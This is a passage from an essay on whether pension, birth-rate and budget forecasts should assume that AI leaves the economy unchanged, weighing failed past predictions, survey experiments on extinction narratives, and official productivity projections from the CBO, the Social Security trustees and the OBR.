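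None of Sumner, Mowshowitz and Mitchell defends the rule on deontological grounds, as a duty that holds even when breaking it would produce better results overall. The closest to such a view is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in automated systems. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object to comparing present wrongs with future catastrophes by multiplying probabilities by numbers of people. Under that method, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs anything that happens only to people alive now. They argue that a person's moral worth, in Kant's sense, is not a quantity that can "swamp current duties", and that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights.

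A pension promise might be a current duty of this sort, though Loi and colleagues write about AI governance and do not discuss pensions. They also do not go as far as endorsing the no-transformation assumption. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods, provided that the focus on numbers does not obscure rights and justice. Their position would forbid a government to sacrifice present rights for a speculative future, but allow it to study that future.

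Another reason for a fixed rule is that people are bad at judging when to make exceptions for themselves. In the LessWrong discussion *Rational retirement plans*, one commenter warns that anyone who finds saving difficult will be tempted to look for an excuse not to try. Forecasts of AI give such people a respectable excuse. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier episode in which, by one account, dozens of people lived as though the end were near. He blames a belief that spread through a social circle and made little physical sense.

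Ministers have a stronger temptation to count on AI. If a minister persuaded the pension forecasters to raise their wage growth forecast from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent because of AI, a gain well short of a transformation, the contribution rate needed in 2060 would fall from 15 per cent to just under 12. The minister could cut contributions by a fifth before an election, and nobody could show for decades that the forecast was wrong. A rule against counting on gains that have not yet appeared in the data would prevent this. The rule might sometimes be too cautious, but a ministry free to recalculate every year would probably err in the direction its minister preferred.

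People can support such a rule for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend that researchers who worry about AI's present effects and those who worry about its distant ones cooperate on this basis. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle an urgent practical question without resolving their deeper disagreement. Sumner and AlgorithmWatch could both want a government to fund its pensions. But their agreement might not outlast a large change in the forecasts, which would give someone who favours the rule as good policy, but not someone who considers it a duty, a reason to abandon it.

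### The record of failed predictions

People have often predicted that the world would end or be transformed. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Mowshowitz observes that believers in a coming Judgment Day often made poor decisions even given their beliefs. A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* quotes the historian Edward Gibbon's remark that such predictions have "not been found agreeable to experience". If such forecasts nearly always fail, a person might do better to ignore the next one than to examine it.

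Secular forecasters have a similar history. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of them happened. As a boy, Sumner heard a talk by Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*. By the time Sumner was old enough to study economics, it was becoming clear that Ehrlich was wrong. This left him sceptical of all forecasts about population and living standards, though he admits he can find no logical reason why today's pessimists about birth rates are mistaken.

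The best-known story about acting on such a forecast concerns the RAND Corporation, where analysts planned for nuclear war. Mowshowitz repeats the claim that its employees paid nothing towards their pensions because they thought they would die before retirement. The evidence for this is narrower, and comes from *The Doomsday Machine*, the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, which reprints part of a 2017 profile by the journalist Andrew Rice, reports only that Ellsberg himself did not bother to pay into RAND's "extremely generous" plan. He died in June 2023 at the age of 92 (Jay, 2023, *To His Last Breath Daniel Ellsberg Fought to Save the World*), so he could have drawn a pension for more than a quarter of a century.

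Ellsberg lost money by not joining the plan, but that doesn't prove he misjudged the odds. If the plan returned five times what he paid in, and a war would have made it worthless, joining was worthwhile unless he put the chance of an ordinary retirement below 20 per cent. That would have been a very gloomy estimate, but the danger was real. In *Excerpts from The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that the Cuban missile crisis came within "a handbreadth" of triggering American plans for general nuclear war, and lists serious false alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. He adds that nobody in government knew until 1983 that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and starve nearly everyone on earth. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that one was unlikely, because people may have been lucky.

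Years of survival are still some evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone in 1960 thought it equally likely that the yearly chance of a fatal nuclear war was 1 per cent or 3 per cent. The probability of surviving sixty years is 55 per cent at the lower rate and 16 per cent at the higher. Having survived, that person should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to about 77 per cent. This is a substantial change, but it leaves nearly one chance in four that the higher rate was correct.

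Even that may be too generous. If the war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record that the prediction came true, so any history of predicted extinctions will contain only failed predictions, whatever the true risk was. On one view, survival therefore gives no reason to lower the probability from 50 per cent. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests otherwise. A prisoner who finds that every marksman has missed could not have observed anything else, yet has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survivors may infer that the risk was probably lower.

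The problem affects only forecasts of events that nobody would survive to check. People would have been alive to see a world government, mass famine or Musk's world without a need for savings, so the failure of such forecasts is ordinary evidence against the people and methods that produced them. The record of failed forecasts is therefore a better reason to distrust predictions that technology will rescue the pension system than to dismiss predictions that it will kill everyone.

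A list of failed prophecies is still an unreliable guide to how often forecasts fail. People collect these failures because they are memorable, and the list can't show what fraction of forecasts succeeded. The industrial revolution did transform society, so someone who dismissed every forecast of radical change would have been wrong about it. Religious end-dates also have little in common with predictions based on measured trends in technology. A closer comparison is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s in the hope of broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, notes that the programme failed even by its own standards. That failure is relevant to today's forecasts, but a single programme from the 1980s can't show whether they are right.

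In *Rational retirement plans*, a commenter uses the point about survivors to give advice much like Barak's. The commenter argues that even if AI kills everyone in 99 per cent of possible worlds, you will experience only the remaining worlds, and in many of those you will want something to live on.

### Whether talk of transformed futures distracts from present harms

Public analysts have another reason for caution, because officials can use their forecasts as an excuse not to act. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of imminent artificial general intelligence lets governments "sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect their citizens. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' effects on the climate. He argued that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so it makes more sense to expand computing and let advanced AI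 solve the problem. AI Now objects that this argument hides the work a solution would need, such as international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. It sees the same reasoning in suggestions that government must be rebuilt for the age of AI, and warns that someone might next conclude that science no longer needs federal funding.

Loi and colleagues ask what happens if AI helps to develop fusion power but the power stations come too late, or if the stations solve the energy problem but not the demand for water. AI Now also doubted in 2025 that artificial general intelligence was close. Its argument about excuses does not depend on that doubt, which looks weaker now that the models have advanced so far. A government that weakens its climate policy because it expects AI to fix the climate exposes its citizens to a risk even if its forecast is reasonable.

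Schmidt was relying on a rescue, but many critics argue more broadly that warnings about AI causing human extinction also draw attention from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords took a similar view but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. If the critics are right, publishing even a careful analysis of a future transformed by AI might do harm.

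Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the claim assumes a fixed supply of attention. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI's effects on society, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. If the total cannot grow, 30 more articles on extinction leave only 50 on present harms. But if alarming stories make editors more interested in AI generally, the total might rise to 150, with 50 on extinction and 100 on present harms. Häggström cites a review by Grunewald, who found that work on present harms gained attention and resources after the wave of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. This doesn't show that the publicity caused the gain, because too much else was happening that year.

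To isolate the effect, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

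The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, as intended, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the effects on those ratings. The adjusted p-value allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

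| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
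| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. It is the largest in the table and just misses significance, so it would have been worrying on its own, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in the third study. Participants in that study also considered immediate harms more likely overall than existential ones. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend warnings about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the results, in which she called such warnings "sci-fi doom".

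The experiments are good evidence that reading such warnings does not make people care less about present harms, at least for the few minutes before they answer a survey. The control group read nothing, so the small increases might come from reading anything about AI. A larger limitation is that the experiments tested individuals, who can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills in the same hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the dispute, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show how it affects funding, expertise and regulation.

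As evidence about institutions, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellow it funded worked for one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows influence, but not that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction might have spent the money on preventing pandemics instead.

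Warnings about extinction may also hold people's attention too poorly to draw much of it away from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty imagining exponential growth.

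Hoes and Gilardi compared worries about AI with other worries about AI, but someone who studies birth rates or pensions needs a comparison between AI and other social problems. Their 19 outcomes included the importance of other social issues, but the results in their article concern AI's own effects. They also don't report whether stories about AI's benefits make voters less willing to pay for pensions, which is the effect that Sumner's lottery gives us reason to fear. The case against promising a rescue therefore still depends on examples such as Schmidt's.

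### Dangers, thresholds and the cost of a fixed rule

If it is irresponsible for a government to assume that AI will rescue its citizens' pensions, it also seems irresponsible to assume that AI will not harm them. Häggström calls it "epistemically reckless" to treat uncertainty as an excuse for assuming that AI with superhuman abilities in every field is decades away or impossible. In the pension example, 15 per cent of wages is enough in 2060. If AI replaced so many workers that total wages were a third lower, the same pensions would need 22.5 per cent. A ministry that plans for the possibility that AI's benefits never arrive should also plan for such a fall in wages.

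The duty therefore requires more than the no-transformation assumption. A cautious ministry would leave out the gains AI might bring but include the losses. That may be sensible for pensions, but it produces a stress test rather than a description of an ordinary future. An analyst who leaves out both cannot defend the choice on grounds of caution alone.

The case for preventing AI disasters does not depend on longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley agree with AlgorithmWatch that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. But they show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. In a country of 50 million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills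 everyone amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born.

Ellsberg eventually adopted a rule of confronting the danger directly. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris, in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, that he thought human survival very unlikely but still tried to prevent nuclear war, saying "I act as if we have a chance". Like Sumner's rule, his applies even when success is unlikely, but it directs effort towards preventing the catastrophe rather than towards other things. He did not present it as everyone's duty. He would not call people crazy for devoting themselves to pleasure, and he thought it very reasonable to give up on saving the world and ease other people's suffering instead.

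A rule that holds at every probability also becomes absurd. If wages had risen by 10 per cent a year for five years and nearly every forecaster expected the growth to continue, a ministry that still raised contributions because it assumed 1.2 per cent growth would be hurting workers for the sake of a principle. Someone who believes in the duty can reply that it has a limit. Philosophers call this threshold deontology, the view that a duty binds until keeping it would do enough harm, after which consequences decide. Many people think this way about promises, which they would keep despite some inconvenience but break to save a life.

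The earlier policy, which costs 20 and returns 100, breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent. A government with a duty to its pensioners might set the threshold at 2 per cent instead. Between those figures, duty favours the policy even though it has an expected loss. To keep its promise, the government accepts an expected loss of 10 at a probability of 10 per cent, and an expected loss of 18 at 2 per cent.

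A sharp threshold is hard to defend, because nothing important changes between 2.1 and 1.9 per cent. The government could instead give extra weight to losses that fall on people who relied on its promise. If it counts each unit a pensioner loses as five units of cost to taxpayers, the return of 100 counts as 500, and the break-even probability falls from 20 to 4 per cent. This removes the sharp threshold, but it turns the duty into a calculation with unequal weights. The ministry must then estimate the probability after all, although a rough estimate is enough. If its advisers' estimates of the chance of an ordinary future range from 10 to 60 per cent, they would disagree about the policy at a break-even probability of 20 per cent, but at 4 per cent they would all recommend funding the pensions.

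## The argument that long-range analysis without AI is wasted effort

A government that funds pensions in case the future turns out to be ordinary, however unlikely that is, still needs people to work out what that future would be like. Some critics think those people are wasting their time when they look more than a few decades ahead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put this view bluntly in an August 2022 essay on the fear that falling birth rates will leave the world underpopulated.

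### Eight arguments about population and one about AI

Most of Alexander's essay sets AI aside and argues, largely from published projections, that underpopulation could make life unpleasant in some countries but will not threaten humanity. World population is projected to keep growing for the rest of the century, mainly because of sub-Saharan Africa. By 2100, immigration would raise the population of the United States from 330 million to about 430 million, while Germany's would shrink from 80 million to 70 million. China's would fall much further, from 1.4 billion to 800 million. That would still be more than the roughly 500 million people it had in the early twentieth century, when many Europeans and Americans were terrified of how numerous the Chinese were.

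He concedes more on ageing and innovation. A society with fewer young workers per pensioner will probably have to raise its retirement age, which he thinks "will suck". It will also have fewer researchers. But he thinks discoveries are becoming so much harder that, without population growth, science in 2100 might run at a tenth of its present speed. A population 30 per cent smaller would cut that to 7 per cent, and he finds it hard to worry about the difference.

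In the ninth section he says his real argument is that "2100 is not a real year". He expects a technological singularity before then, a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless. He thinks AI will probably cause it, and that genetic engineering for intelligence will if AI doesn't. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that neither will, and even odds that 2050 will be ordinary. He concludes that worrying about underpopulation in 2100 is like worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

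His 5 to 10 per cent only approximates the probability that AI stays ordinary. That probability could be lower, because AI could transform society without causing a singularity, or higher, because genetic engineering could cause one while AI stayed ordinary.

The other eight sections make the ninth much more persuasive. If underpopulation would do little harm in an ordinary future, and an ordinary future is improbable, the expected harm is tiny. But Alexander knows that the harm would be small only because he analysed 2100 without AI. Without that analysis, he could not have known whether underpopulation in an ordinary future would be a nuisance or cause a collapse. He even adds an appendix that extends current birth rates to 2250, when America has 450 million Amish. This is consistent with his belief that 2250 will look nothing like that, because he is only stipulating that current rates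 continue.

### Alexander's forecasts in 2026

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Because he expects employers to need time to adopt it, he gives only even odds that it would be doing half of those jobs within ten years. In the scenario he considers most likely, such AI arrives in 2031, more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and economic output rises sharply around 2040.

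These dates make an ordinary 2050 look no more likely than it did in 2022, but according to a footnote, they are conditional on there being no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. Elsewhere in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, and he thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. The 2022 essay did not mention a pause.

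A pause in AI development could make an ordinary future much more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of an ordinary future to 2060 is 10 per cent without a pause and 60 per cent with one. If the chance of a pause is 40 per cent, the overall chance of an ordinary future is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60, or 30 per cent. That may be too high, because a pause might begin only after AI had taken over much office work.

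Alexander also worries that a long pause could end in a social decline that destroys civilisation. He puts the chance at 5 per cent for a thirty-year pause, using what he calls fake numbers. He does not mention birth rates there, but someone with that worry would want to study slow social problems. He gives no new figure to compare with the old 5 to 10 per cent, though he does now make forecasts about 2100, including a 40 per cent chance that it will look like utopia to the people living then.

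### Impossible, unimportant, or less important than AI

"2100 is not a real year" could mean that nobody can forecast 2100, that people can forecast it but today's problems will no longer matter by then, or that anyone tempted to study 2100 should work on AI instead. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

If nobody can predict what happens after a singularity, nobody can know that underpopulation will no longer matter then. Yet Alexander finds it absurd to expect labour shortages in rich countries in 2100, so he can't be relying only on the impossibility of prediction. That impossibility also wouldn't rule out conditional forecasts. Everyone who will be over 34 in 2060 has already been born, so a demographer can estimate fairly well how many pensioners there would be in 2060 without transformative AI. A reader who thinks that scenario unlikely has no reason to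 reject the estimate.

Anyone who claims that today's problems will stop mattering has to explain how each one will. Alexander does this for a possible decline in intelligence. He calculates that average IQ might fall by 2.5 points by 2100 because educated people have fewer children, which is a contested idea, but he expects parents to be able to choose their children's genes long before then. Max Lee does the same for a long list of political disputes in a LessWrong post, *Why do futurists care about the culture war?* Lee wonders why technologists such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel care about issues that a singularity should make irrelevant. After a singularity, Lee argues, people would not need to migrate illegally to escape poverty, and the equivalent of food stamps would buy a better life than a million-dollar salary does now.

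Some replies were about problems that abundance would not solve. One commenter asked who would get the beach houses in Malibu. A more serious reply was that developers might build an AI that follows current human values but that nobody can correct afterwards. Whoever was winning a dispute then might win it permanently, so AI would make the dispute more important. Lee agreed that this made some sense, but thought such an AI would be more likely to go wrong on questions that most people have never considered, such as whether AIs have rights. Another commenter, who had assumed that these disputes could wait thirty years, slightly raised their estimate of the value of working on them.

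Another reply suggested that Musk and Thiel do not believe in a single event that settles everything after it. The commenter who mentioned Malibu agreed with Lee that most of today's social problems are probably no longer worth much effort, because AI will change their importance so much within a decade or two. But the commenter also predicted that job losses would produce a powerful movement against AI, which might ban most uses of it and delay the outcome by a decade or two. That delay would give today's disputes more time to matter.

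### Undercut and outweighed

The remaining claim is that effort is better spent on AI. This is a claim about priorities, and it can be true even if every long-range forecast is accurate. AI undercuts a project if it destroys the project's value, but a project that keeps its value can still be outweighed by something more important. Commenters raised this distinction in 2025, after the research group Rethink Priorities published a post arguing that AI does not make work on other causes useless. One agreed that much of that work was about as valuable as before, but thought this hardly mattered because the main reason to move to AI was that it is so much more important.

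The researchers replied that they had chosen a narrower, more manageable question, and doubted that AI outweighs everything else. Some work on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects that AI would do little to produce. AI makes other projects more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does limited good while most attackers lack the knowledge to use them, but it would matter far more if AI supplied that knowledge.

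Only undercutting defeats an ordinary analysis on its own terms. The pension forecasters said that a contribution of 15 per cent would be enough in 2060. If AI destroys the wages that fund pensions, they are wrong, and if AI makes every pensioner rich, their answer no longer matters. But if preventing an AI disaster is a hundred times more important than pensions, their forecast is still as accurate, and the policy as good, as before. A forecaster persuaded of this might change jobs, but would have no reason to recommend a different contribution rate.

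Whether a project is outweighed also depends on who is choosing. A donor or a young economist can switch to AI, but a finance ministry has to pay pensions whatever it thinks of AI. It also wouldn't make sense for everyone to switch, because each extra person would probably add less to AI safety and leave a larger gap in the work they left. Alexander himself argued in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) that work on near-term and long-term problems need not compete. If work were wasted whenever it mattered less than AI, road repair and cancer research would be wasted too. The objection would then apply to nearly everything people do, so it would give no particular reason to stop making long-range forecasts.

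AI can reduce the value of other work without eliminating it. Another commenter suggested that AI might reduce the expected value of other work by 50 to 90 per cent. Suppose a pension project is worth 100, an AI project is worth 60, and each costs 20. If AI halves the value of the pension project to 50, the AI project becomes the better choice, but the pension project is still worth more than it costs. The researchers accepted that AI could remove a large part of the value of many projects, but they rejected a uniform discount because AI would make some projects more valuable.

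### When a small chance deserves insurance

Homeowners insure against fires much less likely than 5 per cent a year. *bistrofan's shortform* considers a similar case for working on birth rates: if people are very wrong about AI, birth rates are a big problem, so society should put some resources into them. By the break-even calculation, a policy that helps only in an ordinary future must return at least twenty times its cost if that future is 5 per cent likely, and ten times if it is 10 per cent likely. The earlier policy returned five times its cost, so it fails at either probability.

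Insurance is often worth more than its average payout, because people need money most after a large loss. Someone with savings of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 80 has an average loss of 4. If every doubling of savings adds the same amount of wellbeing, full cover is worth up to 7.7 to them, almost twice the average loss. If they have the same chance of losing only 10, the average loss is 0.5, and full cover is worth barely more than that. A small probability therefore justifies much more protection against a catastrophic loss than against a minor one.

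Alexander thinks underpopulation would be closer to a nuisance. The economist Noah Smith disagrees. According to *The Birth Dearth* (2026), a blogger's summary of one of his essays, Smith warns that civilisation will collapse over the next century or two if the decline in fertility cannot be reversed. He also rejects six common responses, including the claim that robots will make human workers unnecessary. A 5 per cent chance of Smith's collapse would justify expensive precautions, while the same chance of Alexander's nuisance would justify almost none. Finding out who is right requires studying the ordinary future. That study costs very little compared with a national programme to raise birth rates, so it can be worthwhile even if the programme is not.

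A government that waited to see whether AI transforms society before spending on birth-rate policy would then have to wait about twenty more years for the policy to produce a worker. At 1.6 children for every two adults, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before, so a country that waited one generation and then stabilised its population would end up with roughly a fifth fewer people than if it had succeeded at once. Raising the birth rate might also be harder by then. *Why low fertility rates are a positive feedback loop* argues that young people in an ageing society gain status more slowly, so they start households later and have fewer children.

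The case for waiting is that a government would learn a great deal. On Alexander's 2026 dates, it would probably know by 2045 whether AI could do most knowledge work. bistrofan thinks serious harm from a shrinking population might begin around 2050, so it doesn't matter to anyone who expects advanced AI much sooner, but adds that a long enough pause in AI would bring the problem back. Even a government that completely trusts the AI forecasters can therefore have reason to insure against population decline, because politicians might stop AI development.

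### Benefits that arrive before 2100

Most policies do some good long before 2100. Alexander gives even odds that the world will still be ordinary in 2050, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.4 per cent a year from 2022. At that rate, the world has an 88 per cent chance of still being ordinary after five years and a 78 per cent chance after ten. The middle of his range for 2100 is 7.5 per cent, which would require the hazard rate to rise to about 3.7 per cent a year after 2050.

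On these figures, a policy that started in 2022 and brings the same benefit every year until 2100, or until a transformation if that comes first, would be expected to bring that benefit for about 31 of the 78 years. It therefore keeps 40 per cent of the value it would have in a world without transformative AI, even though the chance of receiving the final year's benefit is only 7.5 per cent. Judging the whole policy by that final-year chance would undervalue it by a factor of five.

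The argument is strongest against policies whose benefits all come late, such as a payment to parents intended only to produce more taxpayers in 2070. The same payment might also help parents with this year's rent, and Alexander's argument does not apply to that benefit. It also does not apply to most animal welfare work, since a hen that leaves a cage this year is better off this year. This reply is weaker if transformative AI is expected sooner, but it still has some force. Someone who in 2026 gives an ordinary 2040 a 50 per cent chance should, at a constant hazard rate, give five more ordinary years a 78 per cent chance.

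### Labour shortages and mass unemployment

In his sixth section, Alexander says people worry both that there will be too few workers to support the old and that machines will leave workers with nothing to do. He thinks they have to choose between these worries, and he is more worried about unemployment. A labour shortage raises the value of labour relative to capital, so workers can expect good pay, whereas technological unemployment lowers labour's relative value.

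*Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same difficulty. If AI reduces the demand for work, it is unclear why a shortage of young workers would cause an economic collapse. The post cites forecasts from the website Metaculus in which the American labour force participation rate falls from 63 per cent to 58 per cent in 2035 and 46 per cent in the 2040s. These forecasts are weaker evidence of unemployment than they look, because the usual American figure of about 63 per cent covers everyone aged 16 and over, including retired people. Ageing would therefore lower it even if AI took no jobs.

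Alexander is right that a single economy can't have both far too few workers and far too many at the same time, although some employers may be short of nurses while translators are out of work. But his objection doesn't apply to someone who fears the two problems in different possible futures. A minister who thinks an ordinary future and one transformed by AI are equally likely can consistently fear a labour shortage in the first and unemployment in the second.

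The fears can also be consistent if they concern different dates and the labour shortage comes first. Ageing might leave employers short of staff in the early 2030s, and AI might take over much of the work a decade later. The shortage could even speed up automation, since Alexander points out that scarce labour encourages people to invent labour-saving machines. The reverse order is much harder to defend, because someone who expects mass unemployment from AI in the 2040s but a labour shortage in 2100 has to explain why machines could no longer do the work.

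Even if the labour shortage comes before the unemployment, which is the plausible order, there is little reason to raise birth rates for the sake of the workforce. A child born in 2027 turns 20 in 2047, when unemployment would already have replaced the shortage. Anyone who accepts that forecast and still wants more births needs another reason, such as the forum post's argument that most lives are worth living and so more of them would be good in themselves.

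However, ageing and job losses from AI would both leave a pension fund with fewer contributors per pensioner. In the hypothetical country, ageing alone would raise the contribution rate to 22.5 per cent by 2060 if pensions kept pace with wages. If AI also put a quarter of workers out of work, there would be only 1.5 contributors per pensioner, and the rate would rise to 30 per cent unless the government found a way to tax what the machines produced.

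## The argument for analysing several AI futures side by side

An analyst can work out several AI futures separately and see where the conclusion changes, rather than assuming AI away or declining to make projections for 2060. In that year the hypothetical pension system needs contributions of 15 per cent if wages follow their past trend, less than 3 per cent if AI makes them soar, and 22.5 per cent if AI cuts them by a third. A minister who sees only the first figure will think the system is sound, without knowing that this depends on what AI does to wages.

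People who disagree about AI can agree on what each future would require before they argue about probabilities. If one policy is best in every future, they can skip the argument. If not, they know which question about AI they have to settle. A ministry can also show voters what Sumner's lottery win would look like without counting on it in the budget.

The simplest published example is a chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The chart extends the historical line for American output per person along several paths. On the path they find more reasonable, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which leaves the average American a few thousand dollars a year better off by 2050. On another, a benign singularity ends scarcity and the line shoots upwards, and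 on a third, machines turn on humanity and the line falls to zero. Wynne and Derr see little evidence for giving either extreme much weight.

The chart clearly shows that an average of several futures may not match any of them. The midpoint between limitless wealth and extinction is a comfortable income that nobody predicts. But the two extreme lines are sketches that aren't based on a model, so a pension planner can't use them to set a contribution rate.

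### How official forecasters treat AI

Official forecasters mostly publish one forecast of an ordinary future, with a range around it. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that this would add 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how much output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. After ten years, non-farm businesses would produce about 1 per cent more than without AI.

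The Office's long-term projections run to 2056, but it has published no figure for AI's effect after the first decade. It expects total factor productivity in those businesses to grow by an average of 1.1 per cent a year, and federal debt to rise from 101 per cent of GDP to 175 per cent by 2056. The annual deficit would then be 9.1 per cent of GDP, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

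The trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system, look 75 years ahead. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) gives a best estimate that output per hour will eventually grow by 1.63 per cent a year, with a favourable case of 1.93 per cent and an unfavourable one of 1.33 per cent. All three rates are the same as in 2025. Over 75 years, they would multiply output per hour by about 3.4, 4.2 and 2.7 respectively.

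In *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the Social Security Administration's actuaries accept that AI is probably a general-purpose technology, like electricity. But they find no consensus on how much it will raise productivity or for how long, so they rely on long historical trends. Productivity grew by only 1.20 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, and they suggest that AI might help lift growth back to the long-run average they already assume. On this view, a moderate AI boom would raise growth to the official forecast but not above it.

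The trustees' assumption about wages matters at least as much. Workers' pay and the income of the self-employed fell from 61.7 per cent of GDP in 2020 to an estimated 58.0 per cent in 2025. The trustees expect this share to recover to 61.2 per cent by 2035 and then stay roughly constant. Even in their unfavourable case, it recovers to 60.5 per cent. So none of their three cases covers a future in which automation steadily reduces workers' share of income, even though a tax on wages is the system's main source of money.

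Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, looks 50 years ahead in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In its baseline, output per hour grows by an average of 1.4 per cent a year and doubles by 2075. Growth in total factor productivity rises from 0.8 to 1 per cent a year, partly because the effects of Brexit fade and partly because of AI. The Office also calculates a higher case, in which this growth is 1.3 per cent, the rate in the three decades before the financial crisis, and a lower case of 0.2 per cent, the average since then.

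| Forecaster | Horizon | Baseline productivity growth a year | Explicit AI effect | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 30 years | 1.1% (total factor productivity, non-farm business) | +0.1 points for ten years | Separate estimates for faster and slower growth |
| Social Security Trustees | 75 years | 1.63% (output per hour) | None | 1.93% and 1.33% |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | 50 years | 1.4% (output per hour) | Part of a 0.2-point rise in total factor productivity growth | Total factor productivity growth of 1.3% and 0.2% |

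In the higher British case, government debt in 2075 is about 120 per cent of GDP lower than in the baseline, mainly because the forecasters assume that governments do not spend the extra revenue. If spending instead keeps pace with GDP, as it broadly has for fifty years, faster growth reduces debt only slightly. The Office for Budget Responsibility also warns that AI could move income from wages to profits, which Britain taxes less. A politician who hopes that AI will pay for pensions therefore has to predict future government policy as well as the effects of AI.

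### Four futures for the American budget

Dynan and colleagues start from the Congressional Budget Office's projections and add four scenarios for AI. They use the Office's earlier estimates of how growth affects each part of the budget, then adjust for who receives the extra income. They call the scenarios illustrations and do not assign them probabilities, which they think would be exceedingly difficult to do.

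| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Change in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | – | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136 |
| Growing inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16% | 126 |
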